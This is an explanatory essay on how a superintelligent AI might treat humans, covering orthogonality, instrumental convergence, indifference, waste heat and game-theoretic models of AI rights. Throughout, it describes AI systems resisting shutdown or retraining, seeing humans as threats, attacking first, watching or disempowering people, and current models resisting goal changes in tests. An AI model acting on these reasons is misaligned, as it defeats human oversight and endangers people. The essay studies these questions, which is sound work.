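# Would superhuman AI be hostile or indifferent to humans, and could a few well-disposed systems protect them?

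## What do hostility, indifference and benevolence mean for an AI system?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. How such a system would treat people is one of the main disputes in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Some researchers expect it to kill everyone. Others doubt this, often for two reasons. One is that AI systems smarter than humans would have no reason to attack humans who pose no threat to them. The other is that a minority of systems that care about humans could protect them from the rest, given enough computing or bargaining power.

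Both claims use words like "hostile" and "care", which come from human life and apply only loosely to machines, so it helps to start from a system's goals instead.

### Goals and misalignment

In this literature, a goal is roughly an outcome that a system chooses its actions to bring about, whether or not it feels anything. A final goal is one the system values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps with something else. For someone saving for a house, the house (or the life in it) is usually the final goal and the savings are an instrumental one. Hurting people could also be either kind of goal, and people might gain something by becoming harmless if it is instrumental, but not if it is final.

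A system is misaligned when its goals or behaviour are not what humans would want them to be. This condition is so weak that, as the philosopher David Thorstad points out, a system that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would meet it. Knowing only that a system is misaligned therefore gives us almost no information about how it would treat people. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes two much stronger kinds of misalignment that could matter for human survival. A system might give far too little weight to humans losing control of their future, or it might value some other goal so highly that achieving it would outweigh that loss.

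### Could a very intelligent system have any goal at all?

The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named and put in its standard form, is the claim that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which a system can use for any end. His examples include an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and another that calculates digits of pi forever. He also borrows from the philosopher Derek Parfit the example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The preference may well be irrational, but the man could still be a superb planner.

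Bostrom allows for some limits to the thesis. A very simple system may be unable to have complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about which minds are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build, a distinction that people on both sides of the debate sometimes forget.

An older objection, which goes back to Immanuel Kant, is that reason itself may push every sufficiently rational agent toward the same values. *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press) takes this possibility seriously and concludes that the values superintelligent minds converged on might have no place for humans. In that case, even a system built to be friendly could reason its way to values that are not.

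A newer objection is based on how developers make AI. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It says these models absorb human values along with knowledge from human writing, lack the drive to stay alive that evolution gave to animals, and take their goals from users' prompts. This is a reasonable argument about which goals are likely, but it mostly does not address the thesis's claim about which goals are possible. A model that gets its goal from a prompt still has that goal while the task runs, and developers already build language models into agents that plan and act on a user's objective. Heylighen also makes a stronger argument, that no physical computer could evaluate a complete list of values across all real situations. That seems to rule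 out a perfect maximiser, but it is much less clear that it rules out a system that pursues a narrow goal well enough to be dangerous.

### Why different goals can lead to the same behaviour

Instrumental convergence is the idea that we can predict some of a superintelligence's behaviour even if it could want almost anything, because a few instrumental goals help with nearly every final goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro first made the case in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He described several "drives", meaning tendencies that a sufficiently advanced system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them.

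The standard illustration is a chess robot, which Omohundro (2009) used in *AGI-08 Talk* to show that even a harmless-looking goal can cause trouble. The robot's only goal is to play good chess. If someone turns it off, it plays no more chess, so it ranks any action that leads to shutdown very low and works to prevent shutdown. More computers would improve its play, so it has a reason to break into other people's machines. Changing its goals would mean less chess in future, so it also has a reason to protect them, and none of these reasons depends on its attitude toward people.

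Bostrom lists five convergent goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better thinking, better technology, and more resources. Even a modest final goal may lead a system to pursue them. A system told to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to recheck the count, as long as doing so did not set back its other goals. Bostrom adds that the argument applies most clearly to a single system without rivals. Where there are many AI systems, competition among equals complicates it in ways he admitted nobody fully understood.

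How much does all this predict? Thorstad's main criticism is that people slide between three different claims:

- Power would help an agent reach its goals.
- The agent will therefore seek power.
- The agent will seek it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

Money would help most people with most of their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. Getting from the first claim to the third requires an argument about what else the system values, and Thorstad finds the existing arguments inadequate. Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, which uses a formal model of choice to argue that the idea has some truth but limited use for prediction, since we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power until we know what the agent wants. The exception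 is an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which is the case people worry about with superintelligence. Instrumental convergence is probably best read as a reason to seek power that many systems would have, but that other goals could outweigh.

### A scale of attitudes

With these ideas in place, "hostile" and "benevolent" can be given fairly exact meanings.

| Attitude | Meaning | Example |
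|---|---|---|
| Active hostility | The system wants humans harmed or dead for its own sake | An AI hunts down the last survivors on a remote island, at a cost to its other projects |
| Instrumental conflict | The system harms humans because this serves some other goal | The chess robot injures the person trying to unplug it |
| Indifference | Human welfare has no weight at all, for or against | An AI calculating pi covers farmland with solar panels, and famine does not enter its calculations |
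| Slight care | Human survival has a very small positive weight among other goals | An AI takes almost everything in the solar system but leaves the Earth habitable |
| Benevolence | The system would spend real resources to keep humans safe, even if nobody could make it do so | An AI gives a tenth of its computing power to blocking attacks on people |

A system of the last kind is "well-disposed" in the sense that the second hopeful claim requires. Human treatment of horses is a familiar parallel for slight care. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group known for its pessimism about AI, notes in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the horse population fell dramatically after the car arrived, and that the remaining horses exist because some humans like them.

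Instrumental conflict describes what a system does in a particular situation, while the other four attitudes in the table describe how much human welfare counts for it. An indifferent system will fight humans if they are in its way and fighting is the easiest solution. A slightly caring one might do the same if enough was at stake. Showing that a system bears humans no ill will is therefore not enough to show that people are safe around it.

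Most researchers who fear AI do not have in mind the active hostility shown in films. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), who founded the institute where Soares works, discussed Agent Smith from *The Matrix* in a draft chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. Smith is supposedly an artificial mind, yet he ends up sneering at humanity with a recognisably human look of disgust. Yudkowsky put this down to anthropomorphism, the habit of expecting human traits in things that are not human. Disgust and resentment are products of human evolution, and two AI designs might have less in common with each other than a person has with a petunia. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, dismissed the robot rebellion driven by "primate-like resentment" as science fiction. In their view, the danger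 is that humans need scarce resources for which an AI may have other uses.

That reasoning predates language models, which weaken it somewhat. A system trained on human writing has at least been exposed to many descriptions of resentment. If Heylighen is right that such systems pick up human values from text, they probably pick up unpleasant ones too.

The best-known statement of the indifference view is also Yudkowsky's. He wrote that an AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are "made out of atoms which it can use for something ...". Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, quote a version of the line and credit it to the finished chapter, published in 2008 in the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In the chapter, the sentence is about an AI that has already mastered molecular nanotechnology and can rearrange all the matter in the solar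 system, a context that people who quote it usually leave out. The line describes what indifference would mean once a system has overwhelming physical power, and is not an argument that a system will gain that power.

Yudkowsky later made the same point in economic terms, saying that leaving humans alive has an opportunity cost. He addressed this to the economist Bryan Caplan, a sceptic about AI risk. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". Sceptics and those worried about AI risk more often disagree about what follows from a lack of niceness, particularly whether an AI that did not care about humans would leave them alone.

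### Extinction, disempowerment and a good future

"Will AI be safe for humans?" can refer to at least three outcomes. Extinction means that every human dies. Disempowerment means that humans survive but no longer have a say in what happens. A good future means that they survive and get something close to the best they could have hoped for. In a takeover, misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over the world, so humans lose control by definition, but they may or may not survive.

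The discussion under Soares's post distinguished AI takeover from mass death and human extinction. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths nearer to 50% than 99%. Another commenter gave a 50% chance that a misaligned takeover would kill more than 99% of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone, which implies extinction in about a third of such takeovers. The same commenter later came to think mass death and extinction notably less likely. Soares did not rule out a small human future on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo, but thought that this mattered little next to losing the rest of the universe. One participant objected that most people care a lot more about whether they and their families will be killed.

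An argument against one outcome can therefore leave the others just as likely. Proof that killing humans would gain a superintelligence almost nothing would be good evidence against extinction, but it would be fully compatible with humans living on a reservation forever. An argument that AI systems will not seek power counts against takeover, and so against both of the first two outcomes, but humans who keep control can still waste it. Humans could even have pleasant lives without any power if a benevolent system ran things well, though people disagree about whether that would count as a good future.

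### The two claims, stated precisely

The first claim is that a superintelligent system would have no reason to attack humans who pose no threat to it. This is true only if the system does not want humans harmed as an end in itself. It must also judge the humans harmless, and its judgment may differ from theirs. And they must have nothing worth taking by force, including the land they live on and the energy they use. Bostrom addresses the last two conditions in a footnote, writing that humans "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources".

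The word "attack" also makes the claim narrower than it sounds. An AI's industry might overheat the planet and kill everyone without the AI attacking anyone, so people could have very little protection even if the claim is true.

The second claim is that a minority of well-disposed systems could protect humans from the rest if it had enough compute (computing hardware and running time) or enough bargaining power. "Minority" could mean fewer systems or a smaller share of compute and other resources, and the claim changes a good deal depending on the meaning.

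Suppose 5 of 100 AI systems are well-disposed and hold 60% of the compute between them. Each of the 5 has 12% of the total and each of the other 95 has about 0.4%, so a well-disposed system has more than 28 times the compute of a typical rival. Together, the 5 hold most of the power despite being few. Whether that is enough depends on how much harder it is to defend humans than to attack them, but they start with an advantage. If the same 5 systems had only 5% of the compute, they would be outmatched 19 to 1, and it is hard to see how they could win a fight. They would need to use offers or threats to make sparing humans in the other systems' interest.

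## If an AI did not care about humans, would it leave them alone?

An indifferent AI would not try to hurt people or to avoid hurting them, so their safety would depend on what it was doing, where, and on what scale. Several writers have argued that it would mostly operate away from people.

### The case for being left alone

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, has argued for years that AIs will leave Earth. In a keynote speech reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he said that AIs would see that most resources are in space, and very few in Earth's "thin film of biosphere". Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. An AI that wanted energy and materials to build more AIs would therefore go elsewhere, and he expects AIs to cover the whole galaxy within a few hundred thousand years. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial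 Intelligence* (2024), he repeated the argument and added that humans will remain central in the near term.

He also thinks that AIs will mainly be interested in each other. He told the consulting firm BCG that frogs are interested in other frogs and politicians in other politicians, because those are the ones they can cooperate or compete with. People are much smarter than ants but have not set out to kill them, and there are still far more ants than people. In The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he said that you should be afraid when you share goals with someone and have to fight over them, which is why people's worst enemies are other people.

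The software developer Zeljko Svedic makes a related argument, that machines and humans need different habitats. Humans need liquid water, oxygen and a narrow range of temperatures, while water and oxygen corrode metal. Clouds never block a solar panel in space, and in a suitable orbit it has almost no night. If machines did better away from Earth, they would have less reason to compete with people for land. But Earth has some advantages for machines too. Chip factories use a great deal of very pure water, and it is easier to cool a computer with a river than in a vacuum, where heat can only leave as radiation.

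### What other species suggest

The legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez takes the comparison with animals much further in *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*. He argues that powerful agents with conflicting goals usually settle into one of three relationships, none of them catastrophic.

One reason a species or group might leave another alone is mutualism, in which both sides gain. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away and catch rodents more easily near the monkeys. Humans could probably wipe out bees, but we protect them because they pollinate crops. Another reason is avoidance. Swimmers move away from jellyfish, and rival companies and criminal gangs usually look for new markets instead of trying to destroy each other, since a desperate opponent can do a lot of damage. The last is indifference,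 which is how people treat plankton.

Brennan-Marquez thinks that humans might have something to offer an AI. If it wanted a rare orchid, it could build robots to search for one, but it could also hire people to look. He suggests, following the researcher Katja Grace, that humans have never made deals with ants mostly because we can't talk to them, whereas an AI could talk to us.

He also argues that greater capability should not make catastrophe more likely. It would make it easier for an AI to destroy humanity, but also easier to avoid us or cooperate with us, so he expects roughly the mix of outcomes found in nature.

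This seems to be the weakest part of the argument. Capability affects the size of an agent's projects as well as how hard it is to deal with its neighbours. Stone Age people cared no more about plankton than we do, but they had almost no effect on the oceans. Modern industry has a large effect, though people's attitude to plankton did not have to change. Counting relationships between species also gives a lot of weight to creatures that live where humans have never wanted to build anything.

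Brennan-Marquez accepts that indifference can be destructive, as it has been for many rainforest species, and that the outcome would depend entirely on the AI's goals. An AI that wanted to turn Earth into a perfect sphere might doom us, while one that wanted to make art or exhaustively master the board game Go would hardly affect us. But Go is a bad example, because it has around 10^170 legal positions and the observable universe has only around 10^80 atoms, so an AI that wanted to master the game exhaustively would always benefit from more computers.

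### Would humans be worth keeping?

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2025) uses economics to make the mutualism argument more precise. The paper describes an AI that gives human welfare zero weight and wants zinc to make paperclips. Humans own the zinc, and the AI can either buy it or steal it. The AI buys it if governments can punish theft and punishing it costs them less than tolerating it.

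Thompson then considers what happens as humanity's protections are removed one by one. If the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, people can move some of their production to a rival's territory, which gives the local AI a reason to take less. If there are no rivals, the AI effectively owns everything humans will ever produce, and if it takes too much now, people will have little reason to produce more.

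The choice in this second case depends on how patient the AI is. Let S be what it gains by taking everything this year, s the smaller amount it can take in each later year from people who no longer have much reason to work, and T the amount it could collect every year as a tax. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value it now places on a tonne of zinc next year compared with a tonne this year. Taxing is at least as good as stealing when

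T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 100 tonnes, s is 10 and T is 30, then δ must be at least 70/90, or about 0.78. Thompson expects an AI with no natural lifespan to be very patient, so it would probably meet this condition and tax people.

Even an AI with only one chance to take anything might not treat people as badly as it could. People could produce just enough to live on, leaving almost nothing to steal. A reasonably patient AI would then do better by paying them in advance to produce more. Thompson concludes that the very worst outcome is possible only if humans cannot credibly punish the AI, they have nowhere to flee, and the AI is short-sighted. This argument concerns survival much more than a good future. Thompson accepts that people generally do worse as they lose protections, and that an AI with no rivals might keep them as slaves.

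The model depends on human work being worth having. Thompson defends this with comparative advantage, the principle that it can make sense to leave a job to someone who is worse at it if your own time has better uses. The AI might be better than we are at producing zinc but prefer to spend its computing time on interstellar engineering.

One problem with this defence is that having a comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that your work is worth more than your upkeep. Horses still have a comparative advantage in something, but their population fell because, once cars and tractors arrived, a working horse usually cost more in feed and pasture than its work was worth. An AI could make the same comparison for humans. In the example above, suppose that robots using the same land and energy could supply 50 tonnes of zinc a year after running costs. The AI would then get more zinc by replacing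 people with robots than by taxing them 30 tonnes. Its patience would also no longer protect people, because a patient AI is more willing to spend resources upfront on building the robots.

Nate Soares makes a similar point about cows in *But why would the AI kill us?* People keep cows partly because nobody can yet take one apart and turn the pieces into something more useful. If laboratory-grown meat becomes good enough, the cow population may collapse as well. He expects a sufficiently capable AI to stop trading with humans once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. Unlike horses and cows, people can learn new jobs, which would probably delay the same outcome, but it is hard to see why it would prevent it forever.

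An AI that did not care about humans might also interfere with them if it found them useful. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) points out that people keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, without any particular wish to enslave pigs.

### Would an AI keep humans out of curiosity?

An AI might keep humans around because it finds them interesting. Schmidhuber has long worked on artificial curiosity, building systems that run their own experiments to learn new things. He told The Hindu that AIs would be "super interested" in humans for as long as they did not understand life and civilisation. By 2025 he seems to have become more optimistic. Metacast's *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025) describes him as arguing that AI scientists will be fascinated by their own origins and motivated to protect life.

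Yudkowsky and Soares reply to an idea of Schmidhuber's in *Taking the AI's Perspective*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As they describe it, he proposed giving a superintelligence one overriding goal, to find simple explanations for everything it observes. On this view, the AI should value humans because they produce science, which finds simple patterns in complicated observations, and art, in which people often find simplicity beautiful.

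After a talk by Schmidhuber in 2009, Yudkowsky objected that an AI could satisfy the goal with pseudo-random number generators, which are programs that turn a short number, called a seed, into a long stream of digits that looks like noise. The AI could build enormous numbers of devices that print these streams and then reveal the seeds. Each time, a mass of complicated data would suddenly have a very simple explanation. This would satisfy the goal thousands or millions of times more often than keeping humans and talking to them would. Nothing in the goal rules out this activity, however hollow it seems.

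Yudkowsky and Soares support this with a biology experiment. In the late 1970s, Michael Wade and colleagues bred beetles under conditions that favoured groups with slow population growth. Growth slowed because some beetles became worse at laying eggs, some took longer to grow up, and some became cannibals that ate larvae. Most people would have chosen a different solution, such as beetles that ate in moderation.

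*Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also argues that an AI is unlikely to keep people alive for their historical value. It suggests that an AI might instead preserve human brains or keep a digital record of how our atoms were arranged, much as historians preserve medieval documents.

The objection about seeds looks decisive if the AI has only the goal Schmidhuber proposed, but it is less convincing if the AI has a mixture of interests that includes how life works. Earth has the only biosphere we know of, and a superintelligence that wasn't sure it had learned everything from it might wait before destroying it. Nobody knows how long it would wait, and by Schmidhuber's own account the interest fades once the AI understands us.

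### Why indifference could still be fatal

Soares wrote his 2023 post for people who accept that an AI might not care about them but expect it to leave them alone anyway. His first argument is that an AI could burn living things for energy to do whatever it was already doing a little faster. He recalled, without rechecking, that burning a square metre of the biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as collecting sunlight on the same area for a day. That seems roughly right for land, but the oceans contain very little living matter for their size, so burning everything alive on Earth would probably give about as much energy as the planet absorbs from the Sun in two days.

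Soares argues that a superintelligence could harvest Earth's biosphere even with the asteroids and the whole Sun available, because it doesn't have to choose between them. The biosphere is worth harvesting if it contains more energy than it takes to collect. A billionaire might not stop to pick up a coin because the billionaire's time is limited, but an AI could build another machine to do it. This directly answers Schmidhuber, because the resources in space don't give an AI a reason to spare what is here, even if they are a good reason to go there.

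In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, an interview from about 2011, Schmidhuber expected users to build AIs with many different goals, often partly in conflict with those of humans. He said that physics and the available resources would determine which goals helped AIs to multiply. An AI that left usable resources on Earth unused would probably be at a disadvantage in that competition, especially in the early years, when most of the machines would still be here.

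Soares next considers an AI that builds a Dyson sphere around the Sun. This is a hypothetical shell or swarm of solar collectors that captures nearly all of a star's light. Soares writes that the biosphere would freeze, so the AI could kill everyone without touching them. Earth might not freeze, though. Unless the AI stored the energy or beamed it away, the collectors would eventually have to release it as infrared radiation, and some of that could keep Earth fairly warm. Crops would fail either way, because plants need visible light.

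Both sides of this debate compare humans to ants. Schmidhuber notes that we don't try to exterminate ants, while *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* notes that we don't hesitate to destroy an anthill when we build a motorway. Ants have still done well because roads and buildings cover a small share of the land. How humans would fare beside an indifferent superintelligence would likewise depend partly on how much of the Earth it planned to build on.

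Soares argued in 2025 on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". This argument applies even if humans pose no threat to AIs. He also argues that AIs would have a separate reason to kill us, because our ability to build a rival AI would make us a threat.

### A worked example: waste heat

In the comments under Soares's post, Paul Christiano called damage to Earth's climate from rapid industrial growth more important and more intuitively plausible than a Dyson sphere. For example, nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as waste heat, which Earth can lose only by radiating it into space.

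Humans use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (TW), or 20 trillion watts. Sunlight arrives at about 1,361 watts per square metre, Earth presents a disc of about 1.275 × 10^14 square metres to the Sun, and it absorbs about 70% of the light that hits it. Earth therefore absorbs about 122,000 TW, roughly 6,100 times human energy use. Twelve doublings multiply a quantity by 4,096 and thirteen by 8,192, so industry would produce as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun after 12 to 13 doublings of energy use.

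The heat that an object radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature above absolute zero, so doubling the heat that Earth has to lose would raise its temperature by a factor of about 1.19. If the surface warms in proportion, its average temperature would rise from about 15°C to about 69°C.

| Doublings of industry | Power used | Share of absorbed sunlight | Rough warming from waste heat |
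|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (today) | 20 TW | 0.02% | 0.01°C |
| 7 | 2,560 TW | 2% | 1.5°C |
| 10 | 20,500 TW | 17% | 11°C |
| 12 | 82,000 TW | 67% | 40°C |
| 13 | 164,000 TW | 134% | 68°C |

These figures are probably too low, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Much of the world's farming would be in serious trouble by the tenth doubling, well before the two amounts of heat became equal.

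If energy use grew by 2% a year, it would double about every 35 years and reach equality in around 440 years. AI-run factories that built more factories could grow much faster. If they doubled every year, they would reach equality in less than 13 years.

The example makes several assumptions:

- The energy is new to Earth's surface, for example from nuclear fusion. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that Earth would have absorbed anyway, so they add much less heat. They could still cause famine if they covered the farmland.
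- Energy use doubles whenever industry does. If machines became ten times more efficient, that would delay the result by a little over three doublings.
- Nobody shades the Earth. A sunshade could cancel the warming, but each extra watt of waste heat would mean absorbing one watt less of sunlight. At the point of equality, it would have to block all of it.
- Industry keeps growing on Earth. An essay in the magazine Noema calls extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely", partly because of the physical limits that a superintelligence would have to overcome first.

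The last assumption is the most important one, and if Schmidhuber is right, it may be false.

### Does moving industry into space solve the problem?

Moving industry into space solves the heating problem for whatever industry moves, because machines there can radiate their heat away from Earth. Leaving also takes little energy. Lifting a kilogram out of Earth's gravity takes at least 63 million joules, so lifting a million tonnes takes at least the energy humans now use in about 50 minutes. Real rockets would need many times more, but an AI could probably start building in space long before it had doubled Earth's industry twelve times.

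An indifferent AI would still have reason to build on Earth, which has working factories, accessible ores and plenty of water for cooling. In the early years, Earth would probably be the fastest place to expand. The AI would keep adding factories here until the next one was worth more in space, without taking human survival into account. It might limit the heat the factories produced, since computers also work less well when they are hot, but many machines can tolerate temperatures that would kill crops.

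Moving industry into space would protect people from its waste heat for a while, but if growth continued, its solar collectors would eventually compete with Earth for light. The Sun gives out about 380 trillion TW, and industry's power use would reach that about 44 doublings from now. At one doubling a year, that is only about 31 years after its waste heat would have matched the sunlight reaching Earth. The AI would have to leave a gap in the collectors to let sunlight through to us, and a completely indifferent AI would have no reason of its own to do so.

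### How much depends on complete indifference?

Soares argues that if an AI is truly indifferent to humans, and more resources would help it reach its goals, then it probably kills us. After commenters took him to be claiming more, he added a clarification to the top of his post and acknowledged that this point alone does not show that AI will probably kill everyone. That also requires showing that AI systems won't care about us at all, which he believes but did not try to prove in that post. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who rejects the view that extinction is nearly certain, accepts this conditional argument. Christiano thought an AI might kill us for resources because it didn't care about us at all, but he considered this less likely than several other ways that humans might die in an AI takeover.

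One commenter pointed out that an AI that didn't care about humans could still have other reasons to keep them alive. It might want them for trade or research, or worry about how other powerful beings would react if it killed them. These reasons don't need to be strong if sparing humans takes few resources. Leaving a gap in a Dyson sphere for Earth, for example, would give up less than a billionth of the Sun's light.

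## When would an AI treat humans as a threat?

An AI that gave human welfare no weight might leave people alone if it judged them harmless, but it would probably see them as a threat for a while after its creation.

### What humans could do to an AI

People could stop an AI from reaching its goals in at least four ways. They could switch it off or retrain it to pursue different goals, and even the chess robot would have reason to resist both. If it resisted, they could fight it by cutting its power, bombing data centres or shutting down parts of the internet. They could also build a rival superintelligence.

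These threats would shrink at different rates as the AI grew stronger. A company can switch off a chatbot in its own data centres with a few commands, but once an AI had copied itself onto machines around the world, people would have to find every copy. Fighting it would probably work only while humans still ran most of the power stations and chip factories. The ability to build a rival might last longest, since people who have made one superintelligence know how to make another.

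Nate Soares relies on this last threat in *But why would the AI kill us?* He writes that humans alone might stand no chance against a superintelligence, but the next superintelligence they built could be a real problem for it. He thinks the AI would find it easier to take people apart for materials than to protect all its infrastructure from whatever they built next. He also thinks killing people would be easier than watching them closely, because they would keep trying to get around the surveillance.

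Soares's argument, unlike the one about resources, would apply even if humans owned nothing that the AI could use. But the AI might not need to kill people to stop them from building a competitor. Training a leading model takes huge data centres full of chips that very few factories can make. If an AI controlled those factories, it could leave billions of people alive with little risk that they would build a competitor. Better training methods might eventually let people build one with much less hardware, and the AI would then have to watch more people more closely. Even so, the argument seems to support disempowerment more strongly than extinction.

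One commenter under his post thought that even very close supervision would require few of the AI's resources. The AI could assign several superintelligent police to every human, and they could double as carers or run the local infrastructure. The commenter compared the energy they would need with the energy human bodies use, about 100 watts each, or 0.8 terawatts (TW) for 8 billion people.

Current hardware is much less efficient than that. If guarding one person took 10 kilowatts, roughly what a large AI server uses, guarding everyone would take 80 terawatts, about four times as much power as humanity uses today. That would be a huge burden for an AI that had just taken over. If it later captured most of the Sun's light, guarding everyone would take about a fifth of a trillionth of its power.

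### Why the middle period may be the most dangerous

Paul Christiano made a similar distinction in the same discussion. He thought a fairly weak AI might kill most humans because that was the easiest way to win a conflict. It might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out the threats, or have no other way to be sure they weren't dangerous. He called the gain from removing humans a "rounding error" for a very powerful AI, because even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of serious trouble from us much lower than one in a billion.

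Christiano thought it more likely that humans would die because AI systems were fighting each other. Developing a few days faster makes little difference to a society, but it could decide a war between equals, and so could seizing what humans own. Soares replied that he didn't expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could more easily gain a decisive advantage.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein build a theory around this middle period. They divide AI systems by power and class today's as low-power, meaning that humans can reliably control them. High-power systems could reliably defeat humanity. Moderate-power systems are roughly as capable as humans, with wide error bars, so they could win a conflict but could also lose everything.

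Fear of humans matters most in the middle group. A low-power AI has reason to fear people but can't do much about it. A high-power AI has little to fear, but it could still be dangerous because it also has less reason to hold back if it wants the land or energy that people use. Salib and Goldstein write that if the first candidates for legal rights are high-power, "[w]e are dead either way". That goes further than their argument supports, since an AI that could kill everyone at no risk to itself might still not want to.

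### Why each side might attack first

Salib and Goldstein start from the fact that AI systems are legally property. If an AI shares 40% of its owner's goals, the owner will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. An AI that can predict this has a reason to resist, and some current models have resisted changes to their goals in tests. If it fights its owner, the police and the army will probably take the owner's side, so it would do better to disable everyone at once. The owner would keep most of the benefit of shutting the system down, but the rest of the world would share the risk of retaliation.

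In one model, humans and an AI play a game in which each side chooses to attack or ignore the other. "Attack" means trying to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, so deleting or retraining the AI counts as a human attack.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

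If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by staying peaceful. If humans stay peaceful, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for humans. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by staying peaceful.

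The numbers are made up and only their order matters, but that order depends on a surprise attack being very profitable. If attacking a peaceful opponent brought in 2,500 instead of 5,000, perhaps because the victim could retaliate, each side would prefer peace as long as it expected peace from the other. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit the situation, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

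Some obvious solutions fail in the model. Threatening to punish the AI adds no deterrence if it already expects to be deleted. A contract not to attack each other doesn't help either, because a successful attack may leave no courts, or nobody to sue.

Giving AIs a right not to be deleted might help, but only if both sides gain enough from the arrangement. Suppose humans keep an obedient AI working for them, with a total payoff of 5,000 to divide. The AI needs more than 1,000 to prefer obeying to fighting, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone. Giving the AI 1,500 and humans 3,500 satisfies both, but if the total were only 3,999, no split would. The AI would also have to believe that humans would keep respecting the right even if it cost them money.

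### Could contracts keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, much as companies can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time it could use as it liked. A court could enforce a deal of this size, and both sides would gain from it.

In the model, each trade gives each side 3 units. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001 units, slightly more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. An attack would end the trading, so both sides have a reason to keep the peace.

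They say that discounting future gains would generally just require more trades. But it could also mean that no number of trades was enough. If each trade is worth δ times as much as the one before it, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Two sides that traded once a day would have to value a gain a year away at about 80% or more of the same gain today. Peace therefore depends on how patient the two sides are, as it does in Thompson's model of an AI that taxes humans.

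Even when trade is worth more than attacking, an AI that expects humans to attack should attack first, and so should humans who expect the AI to attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights before AI systems are dangerous. Letting weak AIs keep part of what they earn costs humans money, so it would be better evidence of peaceful intentions than a promise.

They also cite evidence from human conflicts. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. This is reasonable evidence that trade makes people less willing to fight, but it comes from conflicts between humans, where neither side expected the other to become a thousand times more capable.

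That expectation could end the cooperation. In Salib and Goldstein's model, cooperation lasts only if trade has no fixed end. If the AI will soon be strong enough to win a conflict with few losses, both sides may be able to predict roughly when trade will end, which would give each a reason to strike before then. The AI could also reach that strength sooner by spending its earnings on more computers, weapons or political influence.

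They propose attaching duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs to buy weapons or to improve themselves without human oversight, and require them to report how they use their computing power. An AI with property would have something to lose by breaking these rules. Humans could also prepare a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked. Losing that production would probably hurt AIs more than people.

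Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AIs rights would, at worst, delay a conflict that would otherwise come almost immediately, although the delay could make it more destructive. Their argument depends heavily on the game they start with. If moderately powerful AIs would mostly have stayed peaceful anyway, giving misaligned ones property could increase the danger.

### Is compromise cheaper than war?

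War destroys things, so there is usually some deal that both sides should prefer to fighting. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which humans and AIs each have a 50% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of all resources. Each side can expect to get 40% of the original resources from fighting, so any split that gives both of them more than that is better than war.

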